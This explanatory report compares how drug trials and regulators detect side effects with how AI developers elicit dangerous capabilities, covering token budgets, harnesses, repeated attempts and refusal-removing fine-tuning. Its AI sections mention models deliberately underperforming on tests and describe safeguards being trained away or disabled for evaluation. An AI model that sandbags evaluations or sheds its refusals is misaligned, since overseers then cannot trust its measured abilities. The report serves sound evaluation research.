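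*Reporting of drug induced depression and fatal and non-fatal suicidal behaviour* describes a rise in British reports about paroxetine after the BBC's *Panorama* programmes suggested a link between the drug and suicidal behaviour. The same paper mentions an apparent association in American reports between isotretinoin, an acne drug, and inflammatory bowel disease, which researchers attributed to an excess of reports from lawyers with lawsuits pending. Some of the extra paroxetine reports may well have described real reactions that people had not thought to report before, but they can't show that the drug had become more dangerous or that it was worse than a drug without television coverage.

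Reports also come without a count of users. If one drug has 200 reports and two million users, and another has 100 reports and 100,000 users, the second has fewer reports but ten times as many per user. Sales data can supply a rough number of users, but the number of people harmed remains unknown, and the share of cases reported may differ between the drugs. The FDA therefore warns against using its reports to calculate how often an event occurs. It adds that the same case can be reported twice, once by the patient and once by the company.

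Reports can also lack details needed for analysis. *Characterization of Psychiatric Adverse Events Reported with Levetiracetam*, a study of an epilepsy drug, had to exclude most of the reports it extracted from the American system because they did not give the patient's age and sex.

### Harms that nobody thought to ask about

Despite these faults, spontaneous reports can reveal a harm that nobody was looking for. Kessler (1993), then head of the FDA, describes how reports from doctors led the agency to discover that the antihistamine terfenadine could cause a dangerous heart rhythm disturbance when patients took it with another drug. A checklist for an antihistamine trial would have covered drowsiness and dry mouth. Even a trial that monitored every patient's heart would have missed the problem if none of them was taking both drugs. As the National Academies explain, a harm that is rare,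 or that the trials were not set up to measure, may go unnoticed until many more people take the drug and their doctors grow suspicious.

Spontaneous reports work best when the harm is rare without the drug. Suppose a drug with a million users causes 100 extra cases a year of some condition, and 6 percent of cases are reported. If only ten of those users would have had the condition anyway, the regulator can expect about seven reports instead of one at most, which stands out. If the condition is a heart attack and 5,000 of the users would have had one anyway, the regulator can expect 306 reports instead of 300, and no one will notice the difference. In practice it would receive far fewer than 300, because doctors rarely suspect a drug when a patient has a common illness.

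Brewer and Colditz (1999) say in *Postmarketing surveillance and adverse drug reactions* that reactions to drugs people take for years are also hard to identify. They argue that regulators need trials, medical records and computerised databases alongside the reports, to find harms the reports miss and to challenge false associations.

### Searching millions of health records

The FDA's main tool for active detection is Sentinel, a very large network of insurance claims and patient health records. Analysts can choose a drug and an outcome without waiting for someone to suspect the drug. They count the outcome among everyone in the network who took the drug and compare the rate with that of people on another treatment. The records show how many people took the drug, which spontaneous reports do not.

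An investigation of weight-loss drugs shows how the methods can work together. In July 2023, the FDA began investigating reports of suicidal thoughts and behaviour in people taking GLP-1 drugs, a class of diabetes and obesity drugs that includes semaglutide (Wegovy). Individual trials had too few cases to show whether the drugs raised the risk. The FDA (2026) combined 91 placebo-controlled trials with 107,910 patients and found no increased risk. In January 2026, it asked the manufacturers to remove the warning about suicidal behaviour from the three weight-loss products that carried it.

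The agency also used Sentinel to compare 2.2 million people with diabetes who had started either a GLP-1 drug or an SGLT2 inhibitor, another type of diabetes medicine. The Sentinel Initiative's *Glucagon-Like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists & Intentional Self-Harm* reports adjusted rates of intentional self-harm of 1.13 cases per 1,000 people per year for GLP-1 drugs and 1.22 for SGLT2 inhibitors. The hazard ratio, which compares the risk over time, was 0.93 (95 percent confidence interval 0.81 to 1.08). A comparison with a third type of diabetes drug gave nearly the same result.

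These figures are reassuring about self-harm that appears in insurance claims. They don't cover suicidal thoughts, which were part of the original concern, or injuries that people treated at home. The claims probably missed such injuries about equally often in both groups, in which case the omission would not bias the ratio. Publicity probably had little effect on the records, because the study period ended in September 2023, two months after the FDA's investigation began. But patients had not started these drugs at random, and the analysts could adjust only for differences that the data contained. Evidence on suicidal thoughts has to come from the trials, where it depends on how staff asked about them.

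Sentinel is active in that analysts check every user's record for the same outcome, but the records themselves are collected largely passively. A symptom enters them only if the patient mentions it, the doctor writes it down and, for insurance claims, someone gives it a billing code. In the Scandinavian antidepressant trial, only two of the 29 women with sexual problems mentioned them before staff asked directly. If women are no more forthcoming with their own doctors, a search of health records would miss most such problems, however many patients it covered.

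## Who decides how trial patients are asked, and what do the rules require?

A trial's sponsor, the company or institution responsible for it, decides how patients are asked about side effects. For a new drug, the sponsor is usually the manufacturer. The sponsor's protocol, the plan that every clinic in the trial must follow, can specify an open question, a checklist or nothing about questioning. Regulators expect sponsors to describe their method and apply it consistently, but their general rules don't require staff to ask about any symptom by name. The main exception is suicidal thoughts, but the FDA's advice on asking about them is only a draft recommendation.

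### What the protocol settles

The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) gives the fullest advice on questioning patients. CIOMS (2007) calls the way staff elicit side effects one of the most important issues in collecting safety data, and one that people rarely address. It also says that protocols are not always specific enough about safety data. If a protocol requires only that staff record adverse events, whoever sees the patient chooses the wording. One nurse may ask "Any problems?" while another asks about each part of the body.

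CIOMS recommends using the same method to ask patients about symptoms before treatment as during it. If staff ask an open question before the first dose and use a checklist afterwards, headaches that patients have had for years will look new.

CIOMS also recommends that staff keep collecting events for at least five half-lives of the drug after the last dose. A half-life is the time the body takes to clear half of the drug, so for a drug with a half-life of one day, that is five days. A trial that stopped there could not show whether a sexual problem lasted for months after treatment. Companies surveyed by CIOMS varied widely in how long they kept collecting events.

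The sponsor can also list certain events as "adverse events of special interest", which get closer attention. CIOMS gives impotence and hair loss as examples of events that are not medically serious but can affect quality of life. If the sponsor lists impotence, it should define the problem in the protocol and have staff monitor it closely. Staff should also follow any patient who still has the problem at the end of the trial until it clears up, stabilises or reaches an outcome set in advance. The count of sexual dysfunction in an antidepressant trial may therefore depend more on whether the sponsor lists it than on the wording of the general question.

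CIOMS wants doctors to record a diagnosis where possible, rather than each symptom, so that a patient with fever, cough and aching muscles counts as one case of flu. This keeps long lists of vague symptoms out of the prescribing information, but it could hide a side effect if a doctor assumes that a depressed patient's loss of interest in sex is part of the depression.

### What a company gains from a low count

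The side effect rates found in a company's trials end up in the drug's prescribing information. In 2005 the FDA issued guidance instructing staff who review the safety of new drugs to draw up a table of common adverse events, generally those affecting at least 1 percent of patients, as the basis for the table in the prescribing information. A doctor choosing between two antidepressants may well prefer the one with the lower rate of sexual problems, without knowing how either company asked its patients about them.

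A low count also makes a real harm harder to detect. Suppose a drug raises the rate of some problem from 1 to 5 percent. A trial with 1,500 patients per group would almost certainly detect this if staff recorded every case. If patients report only one case in ten when asked an open question, the recorded rates are 0.1 and 0.5 percent. CIOMS calculated that a trial of that size has only a 39 percent chance of finding such a difference statistically significant.

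Some of the FDA's advice to its reviewers may have strengthened companies' incentive not to look hard for side effects. The agency said that some effects, including reduced sexual function, are "notoriously difficult to detect" unless researchers specifically ask about them. It told reviewers to base the rates on a study designed to find these effects, if the company had done one. This is the right way to get an accurate rate, but it means that a company that looks harder may get a higher figure in its own prescribing information. The first company to use a checklist will also look worse than competitors whose figures come from open questions. Requiring every company to use the same method would remove that disadvantage.

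Companies don't always benefit from a low count. A company that believes its drug is gentler than an older one has good reason to ask about side effects thoroughly. Bristol-Myers Squibb, for example, stood to gain from the Spanish comparison of antidepressants, in which its drug nefazodone did well. The FDA's guidance mentions studies meant to show that a new antihistamine is less sedating, or that a new blood-pressure drug causes less coughing. The FDA insists that such studies include the older drug. If a study compares the new drug only with placebo and finds no extra drowsiness, either the drug doesn't cause drowsiness or the study was unable to detect it.

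### Innocent reasons for an open question

A company that uses only open questions can say it is following expert advice. CIOMS thinks it "probably best" to use general questions such as "How have you felt since I saw you last?" and advises against reading out a list of possible reactions. Its main concern is that questions may lead the patient, since even "Has the medication affected you in any way?" might imply that it could have.

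The concern about suggesting symptoms is reasonable, but CIOMS's advice is not entirely consistent. It also says that staff should alert patients to signs of medically important reactions, such as muscle pain in a statin trial, though only in special circumstances. In the finasteride trial, a warning about sexual side effects roughly tripled reports of them, although all the men answered the same direct questions. If warnings suggest symptoms more than neutral questions do, the fear of suggestion is a weak reason to avoid a checklist in a trial where patients have already read about side effects on the consent form.

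CIOMS noted that the subject had not received much attention. By then, more than a dozen of the comparisons that Allen and colleagues later reviewed had been published. They did not settle which method is best, and Allen and colleagues still found no consensus in 2018.

Workload is another reason. CIOMS warns that sponsors often collect more data than they will analyse, which wastes investigators' time and can lower the quality of the other data. Busy clinic staff who have to ask every patient about fifty symptoms may do it carelessly.

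A company may also want its new results to be comparable with its old ones. CIOMS recommends using the same method across a company's trials where possible, and the FDA told reviewers that they should not usually pool results from open questions with those from checklists. A company that switches to a checklist halfway through testing a drug would therefore have two smaller data sets instead of one large one. Finally, an open question can bring up a harm that nobody thought to put on a list. That is a good reason to include one, but staff can ask it first and still use the checklist afterwards.

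The available surveys and comparisons do not show that sponsors choose passive methods to hide harm. They record what trial teams did but not why, and a company that wanted a low count would use the same open question as one following CIOMS's advice. Evidence of intent would have to come from something like internal company documents.

The evidence on effects is much better, and most of it comes from the direct comparisons of open questions and checklists. *Adverse effects*, a chapter of Cochrane's handbook (Peryer, Golder and colleagues, 2024), also cites research by Chou and colleagues, who found that studies with weaker methods gave lower estimates of harm in one of the two sets they examined. An open question can make a drug look safer whether or not the company intends it to.

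### What journal articles disclose

Readers can allow for how a trial detected side effects only if the trial's article describes the method. *Analysis and reporting of adverse events in randomised controlled trials* (Phillips, Hazell and colleagues, 2019) examined 184 drug trials published in 2015 and 2016 in four leading medical journals: the *BMJ*, *JAMA*, the *Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*. More than half of the trials had some industry funding.

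| What the article reported | Share of 184 trials |
|---|---|
| Some form of passive collection | 62% |
| Details of the questions or other prompts used | 29% |
| No method of collecting adverse events | 38% |
| Results of clinical examinations | 83% |
| Results of laboratory tests | 79% |

Phillips and colleagues counted prompts such as questionnaires and questions about specific events as passive collection, though these can be active methods. The 62 percent therefore does not mean that most trials relied on patients to speak up, and the survey can't show how many trials asked about symptoms by name. It shows more clearly that about seven in ten articles did not say what staff had asked. Phillips and colleagues expected these journals to be better than average, so articles elsewhere may well disclose less.

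The CONSORT group had already published recommendations on reporting harms in 2004, but none of the 184 articles cited them.

More recent work suggests that the problem lies partly in the trial documents. Even from these documents, Hong and colleagues could not determine how staff had looked for about a fifth of the events of special interest.

Failing to describe how a trial collected harms is a particular problem when the trial reports no cases of one. Peryer and colleagues advise people who combine trials to record a zero only if the report explicitly gives one, and even then to check whether staff had looked for the event or merely waited to hear about it, which is impossible if the article doesn't describe its method.

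### What the FDA asked of its reviewers

In its 2005 guidance, the FDA told reviewers to describe how a company had elicited adverse events, including whether staff used checklists, how often they assessed patients, and whether the approach differed between trials. If a company used checklists in the United States and open questions in Europe, for example, the reviewer was to consider whether the difference affected the quality of the information.

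Reviewers also had to judge whether the company had tried hard enough to find the reactions expected from that type of drug. One of the FDA's examples was sexual dysfunction with SSRIs. If the company had not looked for a reaction, the reviewer had to discuss whether it should have.

In an example from the guidance, the company that developed zonisamide, an epilepsy drug, submitted laboratory results that did not include bicarbonate, a substance that helps control the blood's acidity. The FDA noticed the omission only after approving the drug. Zonisamide turned out to make patients' blood too acidic, which the missing measurements could have revealed earlier. If trial staff never ask patients about orgasm, the results have a similar gap, but a reviewer can spot a missing blood test more easily than a missing question.

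This guidance for FDA reviewers gave the agency some power over companies. Reviewers could identify problems for a company to investigate before or after approval, and missing data could affect the agency's decision. But the guidance did not say which method companies had to use, and the FDA uses "should" in its guidance for things it recommends but does not require.

The US trial registry asks whether trialists collected adverse events systematically, but it doesn't require systematic collection. Cancer trial teams that use the PRO-CTCAE patient questionnaire still have to decide which of its 78 symptoms to ask about, and how often.

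### When sponsors may collect less

A newer international guideline lets sponsors collect less safety information once a drug is well understood. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH guideline E19 on a selective approach to safety data collection* (2022) took effect in March 2023, and FDA's *E19 A Selective Approach to Safety Data Collection* (2022) is the same text for the United States. It mainly covers trials of drugs already on the market, although in rare cases it can apply to late trials before approval. It excludes gene therapies and trials in rare diseases.

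Under the guideline, staff should generally still record serious adverse events, overdoses, pregnancies, events that make a patient stop the drug, and any events of special interest that the protocol names. They may record other non-serious events less often or not at all, and may do fewer routine laboratory tests and examinations. Doctors must still look after their patients as usual and note adverse events in the medical records, but they don't have to pass all this information to the sponsor. Sponsors should agree on the plan with regulators beforehand.

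"Serious" has much the same narrow meaning here as in TORDIA, so loss of orgasm will not usually qualify, however much it matters to the patient. With regulators' agreement, a company testing an approved antidepressant for a new use could therefore leave out most sexual side effects unless the protocol lists them as of special interest.

The guideline lists 14 factors for deciding whether a drug is understood well enough, including the number of patients in earlier trials, how consistent the results were, and how thoroughly staff monitored safety. No single factor is decisive. If all of a drug's earlier trials relied on open questions, they may have found low rates of sexual problems in thousands of patients, and those rates could be consistent because every trial missed the same kinds of cases. Regulators can guard against this by giving most weight to how thorough the monitoring was, but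 the guideline does not specify how staff should have questioned patients.

The draft divided opinion in Europe, where some feared it would jeopardise data collection, according to Citeline's *Opinion Split Over ICH Proposal To Limit Safety Data Collection*. The final text acknowledges that sponsors cannot later answer questions about data they never collected. It also says that full data may still be necessary when a drug moves from a severe disease to a milder one, such as migraine, because patients with less to gain should accept less risk.

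Collecting less is easiest to justify in very large trials. A sponsor may need to follow many thousands of patients for several years to find out whether a drug prevents heart attacks, and long interviews at every visit could make the trial unaffordable. The guideline also describes ways to combine thorough and limited collection. In a vaccine trial, for example, staff might collect expected symptoms daily for a week, all other adverse events for about four weeks, and only serious events and those of special interest for at least six months.

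A sponsor can also collect full data from only a random sample of patients or clinics. The sample can be small if the side effect is common. In the three pooled SSRI trials, 33.5 percent of patients on the drug and 10.1 percent on placebo developed trouble with orgasm. By the formula used earlier for the invented drug, about 45 patients per group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that large. A sponsor with 10,000 patients could ask a few hundred of them, chosen at random, direct questions about sex at little extra cost, but a sample that small would miss rarer harms.

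## How much does testing effort change the dangerous capabilities found in AI models?

Testers who work harder to draw out an AI model's abilities often find much more than a quick test would. In one biology test, a model scored zero because it refused to answer, then scored above human experts after its developer retrained it. In hacking tests, scores often keep rising as testers allow more computing time. But some kinds of effort make little difference, and others may give the model a new ability.

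A dangerous capability is an ability that could enable severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks unaided or helping a novice make a biological weapon. Companies and government bodies test for these abilities with safer substitutes. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model must find a hidden piece of text by breaking into a program or website built for the test. In a cyber range, the model must take over a simulated network step by step. Biology tests are mostly written questions, such as what went wrong in a laboratory procedure.

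If a model passes a test for a dangerous capability, it can do the task, provided it didn't find the answer online. A failure is much weaker evidence that it can't. The model may have refused, lacked a tool that any hacker would have, or run out of time. It may also have failed by chance, because language models choose their words partly at random and can succeed on the next attempt. It may even have underperformed on purpose. Concluding from one failed attempt that a model can't do a task is like recording no side effects in a drug trial because the patient didn't mention any.

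Capability elicitation is the work testers do to get the best performance from a model. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says testers should look for the score that a motivated bad actor could probably reach with comparable effort. It also says that nobody knows how much effort is enough, because there is always another way to improve a model's performance.

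### Ways of trying harder

The easiest way to test a model more thoroughly is to write a better prompt. Testers can rewrite the instructions, add a worked example, or tell the model to plan before it acts. They can also improve the harness, the software around the model. The harness determines which tools the model can use, such as a web browser or a debugger, and what information it keeps from one step to the next.

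Testers can allow more attempts, or more computing time for each attempt. They usually measure computing time in tokens, the short chunks of text that a model reads and writes. An attempt ends when the model reaches its token limit, even if it has not finished the task.

Testers can change the model itself through further training, known as fine-tuning. They can train it on tasks like those in the test, or train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Developers sometimes keep a version that doesn't refuse such requests for use in testing.

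Researchers have known for some years that testing effort affects the capabilities they find. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues estimated that many techniques applied after a model's main training raised its scores as much as using five times the computation in training would have. In 2024, Google's Project Naptime gave language models a debugger and other tools that human security researchers use, and the top score on one set of tests for a common software flaw rose from 0.05 to 1.00. Today's models are far stronger, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

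### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose that a model has a probability p of completing a task at each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails k times in a row is (1 − p)^k, so:

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model succeeds on 2 percent of tries, at least one success appears in 18 percent of sets of ten tries and 87 percent of sets of a hundred. The same calculation gives the chance that a drug trial will include at least one case of a rare side effect.

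If a model succeeds at a task in about 2 percent of attempts, a tester needs about 150 attempts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it succeed at least once. A model that succeeds one time in five will still fail five attempts in a row about a third of the time.

The formula applies to a single task, and using it on an average success rate across tasks can badly overestimate what more attempts will achieve. Suppose a model solves an average of 2 percent of 100 tasks on each attempt. If each task has a 2 percent chance of being solved, a hundred attempts at every task will solve about 87 of them. If the model always solves two of the tasks and can never solve the other 98, a hundred attempts will still solve only two.

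Real tests fall in between. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields, the success rate was 42 percent with one long attempt and 61 percent with ten shorter ones. If each short attempt had even a 30 percent chance on every question, ten would have solved 97 percent of them. Many questions must therefore have been much harder for the models than others.

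On tests of programming and mathematics, splitting the budget into shorter attempts raised scores by only 3 to 6 percentage points. Three of the newer models did slightly worse in mathematics with ten short attempts than with one long one, presumably because some problems take longer to solve than a short attempt allows.

How many attempts an attacker can realistically make depends on the task. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that an OpenAI model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 percent of a set of professional-level capture-the-flag challenges. They think a well-funded attacker could make that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, where failures go unnoticed. Hundreds of failed break-ins on a live system would probably attract attention.

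The price of each attempt also matters. If an attempt costs $10 and succeeds 2 percent of the time, each success costs $500 on average, which is a small sum for a criminal gang targeting a bank.

### More computing time for the same model

The best evidence on computing time comes from hacking tests. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published by AISI in March 2026, describes tests that AISI and Irregular, a security company, ran on their own private tasks. The models solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only when AISI raised the budget for each attempt from 10 million tokens to 50 million. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that the models could not solve those tasks.

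Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points, so going from 25 million to 50 million tokens gained about as much as going from 1 million to 2 million, but the extra tokens cost 25 times as much. The average attempt at the highest limit still cost only about $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. At the average price, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,600 per model.

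AISI warns that it ran too few attempts to estimate success rates precisely. It also couldn't tell exactly how much of the gain came from the models and how much from the harness, which summarised earlier work so that the models could keep going.

McFadyen and colleagues then tested six models on five subjects outside hacking, using much larger token budgets than usual. The table shows the average gain when the budget increased from the largest in common use to the largest they tried. The last column gives the gain per tenfold increase in tokens, calculated from their figures.

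| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
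| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues describe the gains on the two software tests as limited. That seems right for SWE-Bench Pro, but the budget for TerminalBench rose by only about a third, and scores there were climbing at a faster rate per tenfold increase in budget than on Humanity's Last Exam. The mathematics figure is imprecise because it is based on 12 problems.

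The size of the reported gain can also depend on the starting point. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a later summary of this research, reports a gain of about 25 percent on the two software tests because it measures from 1 million tokens.

On HealthBench, more computing time made almost no difference. AISI suggests that it helps most where a model can check its own work, such as by running a program or trying a break-in. If so, hacking is one of the areas where testing with a small computing budget is most misleading. On AISI's capture-the-flag challenges, all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens, so their scores are minimum estimates of what they can do.

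### Longer tasks and newer models

When testers lower the limit on tokens, the longest tasks are the first that models fail to finish. AISI found that a model uses thousands of tokens on a task that would take a person a minute, and millions on one that would take an hour. One of AISI's cyber ranges, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a limit of less than 30 million tokens.

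The token budget affects the time horizon, a popular summary of progress. AISI defines this as the length of task that a model completes 80 percent of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the best models on AISI's capture-the-flag challenges, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate from about 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour estimate is unreliable because AISI says elsewhere that the longest task in this set takes 12 hours, so the estimate must have come from extending a fitted curve beyond the longest task.

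Newer models also gained more than older ones from the extra tokens. Among models released over the past year, the upward trend in time horizons was about 60 percent steeper with the larger budget. So a small budget can hide differences between models, as passive questioning can hide differences between drugs.

A small fixed budget is still useful for comparing new models with older ones. According to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, AISI kept its limit of 2.5 million tokens for tracking time horizons so that results would stay comparable. CIOMS recommends using one method across a drug company's trials for much the same reason. But such a limit may be far too low for judging whether a new model is dangerous.

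### The same model in different software

Changing the harness can affect results as much as changing the budget, and it need not cost more. The clearest example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning rather than dangerous capabilities, in which players have to work out the rules and goals of simple games for themselves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored at best 62.7 percent in the organisation's standard harness and 99.9 percent in one adapted to OpenAI's models.

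In the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. The adapted harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long sessions, so the model can build on its earlier work. The adapted harness produced the better result and cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

The effect was greatest at the "low" reasoning setting, where the model scored 17.5 percent in the standard harness and 98.0 percent in the adapted one. In the standard harness, the model scored higher with reasoning turned off (35.2 percent) than at the low setting. In November 2026, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent in the standard harness and 100 percent in the adapted one, according to ARC Prize results quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

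According to ARC Prize, the adapted harness gave the model a better memory but no rules or solutions, so the model still had to work out the games. The headline of The Next Web's critical article about the earlier model, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, therefore goes too far. The standard score is fairer for comparing models from different companies because they all use the same software. The higher score is more informative about what a model can do when someone sets it up well. ARC Prize now publishes both.

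### Training a model to do harm

Wallace and colleagues, all at OpenAI, went further than changing the software. In August 2025 the company was preparing to release gpt-oss, an open-weight model that anyone can download and train further. Testing only the released version would have missed what an attacker could turn it into, so the researchers trained it to be as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and millions of dollars for computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

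Researchers first rewarded an AI model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut its refusals to nearly zero without reducing its general abilities. They then trained it on biology problems and on using a web browser. On a test about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while human experts scored about 20 percent. After the extra training, the model scored higher than the experts.

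Other biology results improved less. The model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had created training data for that skill. Taking the most common answer from several copies of the model did not help either.

The training did little to improve the model's hacking. The researchers used 264 capture-the-flag challenges and gave the model a browser, but blocked sites that contained the solutions. Its score on harder challenges rose slightly, but the increase could be due to chance. The model had never refused these tasks, so the training had no refusals to remove. It didn't try to use the browser in 74 percent of cases, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4 percent.

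Three further techniques added at most four percentage points each. On five cyber ranges, the model never succeeded without hints. Its failures were mostly general, such as wasting time on slow commands, mishandling tools and stopping too early.

These failures are stronger evidence than a single failed attempt would be, because the researchers had tried many ways to avoid them. But they acknowledge that their harness was simple and that others had obtained better results with more elaborate ones. The model is also more than a year old, and its failure on the ranges is a poor guide to what newer models can do. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that, with their cyber safeguards disabled, both models took over AISI's hardest range in every completed run, which the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

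OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that even the retrained gpt-oss did not reach the company's "High" level of danger in biology or hacking. In biology, that level means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI had an interest in this conclusion because it wanted to release the model, but it asked outsiders to examine the method. One of them was METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR reviewed how OpenAI had done the retraining but did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release it.

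The researchers also compared the retrained gpt-oss with other companies' open-weight models, which they had not retrained. This is like comparing a count of one drug's side effects from a checklist with a count of another's from volunteered reports. The mismatch made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to the others, which strengthens OpenAI's claim that releasing the model would add little to what attackers already had.

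### Revealing an ability or creating one

Just as a checklist of side effects can produce false reports, a test that gives a model too much help can make it seem more capable than it is. For example, if testers tell a model which computer on a network to attack, its success doesn't show that it could have found that computer itself. Testers can also give help by accident, as in AISI's Zero Energy test, where a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same access, its failure suggests that the error alone did not make the test easy.

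Even telling a model whether its answer is right can greatly raise its success rate. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly and, in half of the runs, told them whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting raised the success rate by 25.2 percentage points with this feedback and by 9.3 without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without.

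Feedback is realistic in hacking, because an attacker can see whether a break-in has worked. But someone who asks an expert-level biology question has no answer key, so a score obtained with feedback exaggerates how useful the model would be to them.

The score without feedback can also be too high, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any submitted answer was correct. A novice who receives five different sets of instructions for a dangerous experiment, one of them correct, may not know which to follow. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most tests. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

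Training makes it hardest to tell whether testers have revealed an ability or added one. Rewarding a model for complying does not teach it biology, so removing refusals mostly reveals what it can already do. But Wallace and colleagues also trained gpt-oss on biology problems, and they say the gains came partly from compliance and partly from greater ability. They attribute most of the improvement to removing refusals and to the browser.

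Testing a model on tasks unlike those it trained on gives some idea of whether training taught it the answers. Wallace and colleagues kept their professional-level challenges out of the training data for a similar reason. Testers could also give a weaker model the same training as a control. If the weaker model then did as well as the stronger one, the ability probably came mainly from the training. Neither method can sharply separate what training added from what the model could already do, because a model that learns a skill from very few examples must already have had most of what it needed.

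Who can train the model determines how much it matters whether training revealed a dangerous ability or created it. If an attacker can download a model and, for a few thousand dollars, train it to help make a weapon, the danger is the same either way. If the model runs only on its developer's computers and outsiders cannot retrain it, abilities that appear only after heavy training are weak evidence of what outsiders could do with it, though they would still matter if someone stole the model.

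## How hard do AI developers look for dangerous capabilities, and what must they disclose?

AI developers test their own models for dangerous capabilities and largely decide how hard to look. The leading companies publish long reports on these tests, but readers often can't tell whether a low score means that the model is weak or that the testers did too little to bring out its abilities. The European Union's code of practice sets a general standard of effort. American state laws mostly require developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

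### What a developer gains from a low score

An AI developer that tests its own model, like a drug company that runs its own trial, chooses the method and can gain from finding little. The developer decides how many attempts the model gets, which tools the model can use and whether to remove the model's refusals. A low score can spare the developer expensive precautions.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 shows how precautions against a dangerous capability can make a model less useful. A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a model, and these two are the same model with different safeguards. Because the model's hacking skills had improved, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable, the version for the general public. It acknowledges that its filters will block some harmless requests. OpenAI (2026) rated GPT-6 Astra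 "Critical" for hacking, the top level on its scale. It describes precautions including stricter isolation during development and monitoring of the model's reasoning. It also planned to limit the most advanced hacking features to a group of testers at first.

The comparison with drug companies is imperfect because they can rarely profit from a side effect, whereas customers pay for models that can find security flaws. Anthropic, for example, sells a product that uses Mythos 5.1 to find them. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to bring out a model's hacking ability as well as a reason to play it down. There is no such market for helping novices make biological weapons, so developers are probably more tempted to look less hard for that ability. OpenAI's "Critical" rating is evidence that developers sometimes publish unwelcome results, but not that they look equally hard for every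 danger.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that studies supported by AI companies with a commercial stake in the results have an inherent conflict of interest. It asks researchers to declare even free access to a model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites rules on the independence of financial auditors, the medical journal editors' statement on registering clinical trials, and a forthcoming protocol for registering AI tests in advance. Registration would make it more difficult to drop a test quietly after seeing the result, but it would not make anyone test harder.

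### What the latest reports disclose

To interpret a low score, a reader needs to know the number of attempts, the computing budget, the tools, any special training, and whether the model could refuse. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, notes that published reports may not make clear whether the model's limits or the testers' limits caused a poor result.

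Anthropic is fairly open about which version of the model it tested. It labels the results in each section of the system card as Fable 5.1 or Mythos 5.1, and uses Mythos where it wants to measure underlying ability. Anthropic describes Mythos in one place as having no safeguards and in another as having more permissive ones. But Mythos still refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models, because relaxing the filters around a model does not remove the refusals it learned in training.

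For some tests Anthropic used a "helpful-only" variant, which has no safeguards. In a simulated campaign to manipulate public opinion, this variant of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range for one of the company's danger thresholds. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed so easy that it could not distinguish between strong models, and because the targets were simulated people. These criticisms are fair, but they would apply to a low score too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports a similar test in which a helpful-only variant of that model did slightly worse than Mythos 5.1.

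According to *GPT-6 Astra*, noze's article about the model's release, OpenAI measured its highest hacking scores without the safeguards that ordinary users face. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code, Astra solved 88.0 percent of tasks at the first attempt and 99.2 percent within four. The older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9 and 68.7 percent. Astra's first-attempt score alone understates what it can do, because the share of tasks it failed fell from about one in eight to less than one in a hundred when it had four attempts.

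Google's safety reporting has changed considerably since 2025, when Fortune reported criticism of its thin safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The critic, Kevin Bankston, suggested that Google might have released the model before finishing its safety tests. Google was calling the model a "preview" while making it widely available, and promised a fuller report "once per model family". Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages. It has a general section on elicitation, further elicitation sections for hacking and manipulation, and several sections on outside testing. The weapons section also covers deliberate underperformance by the model.

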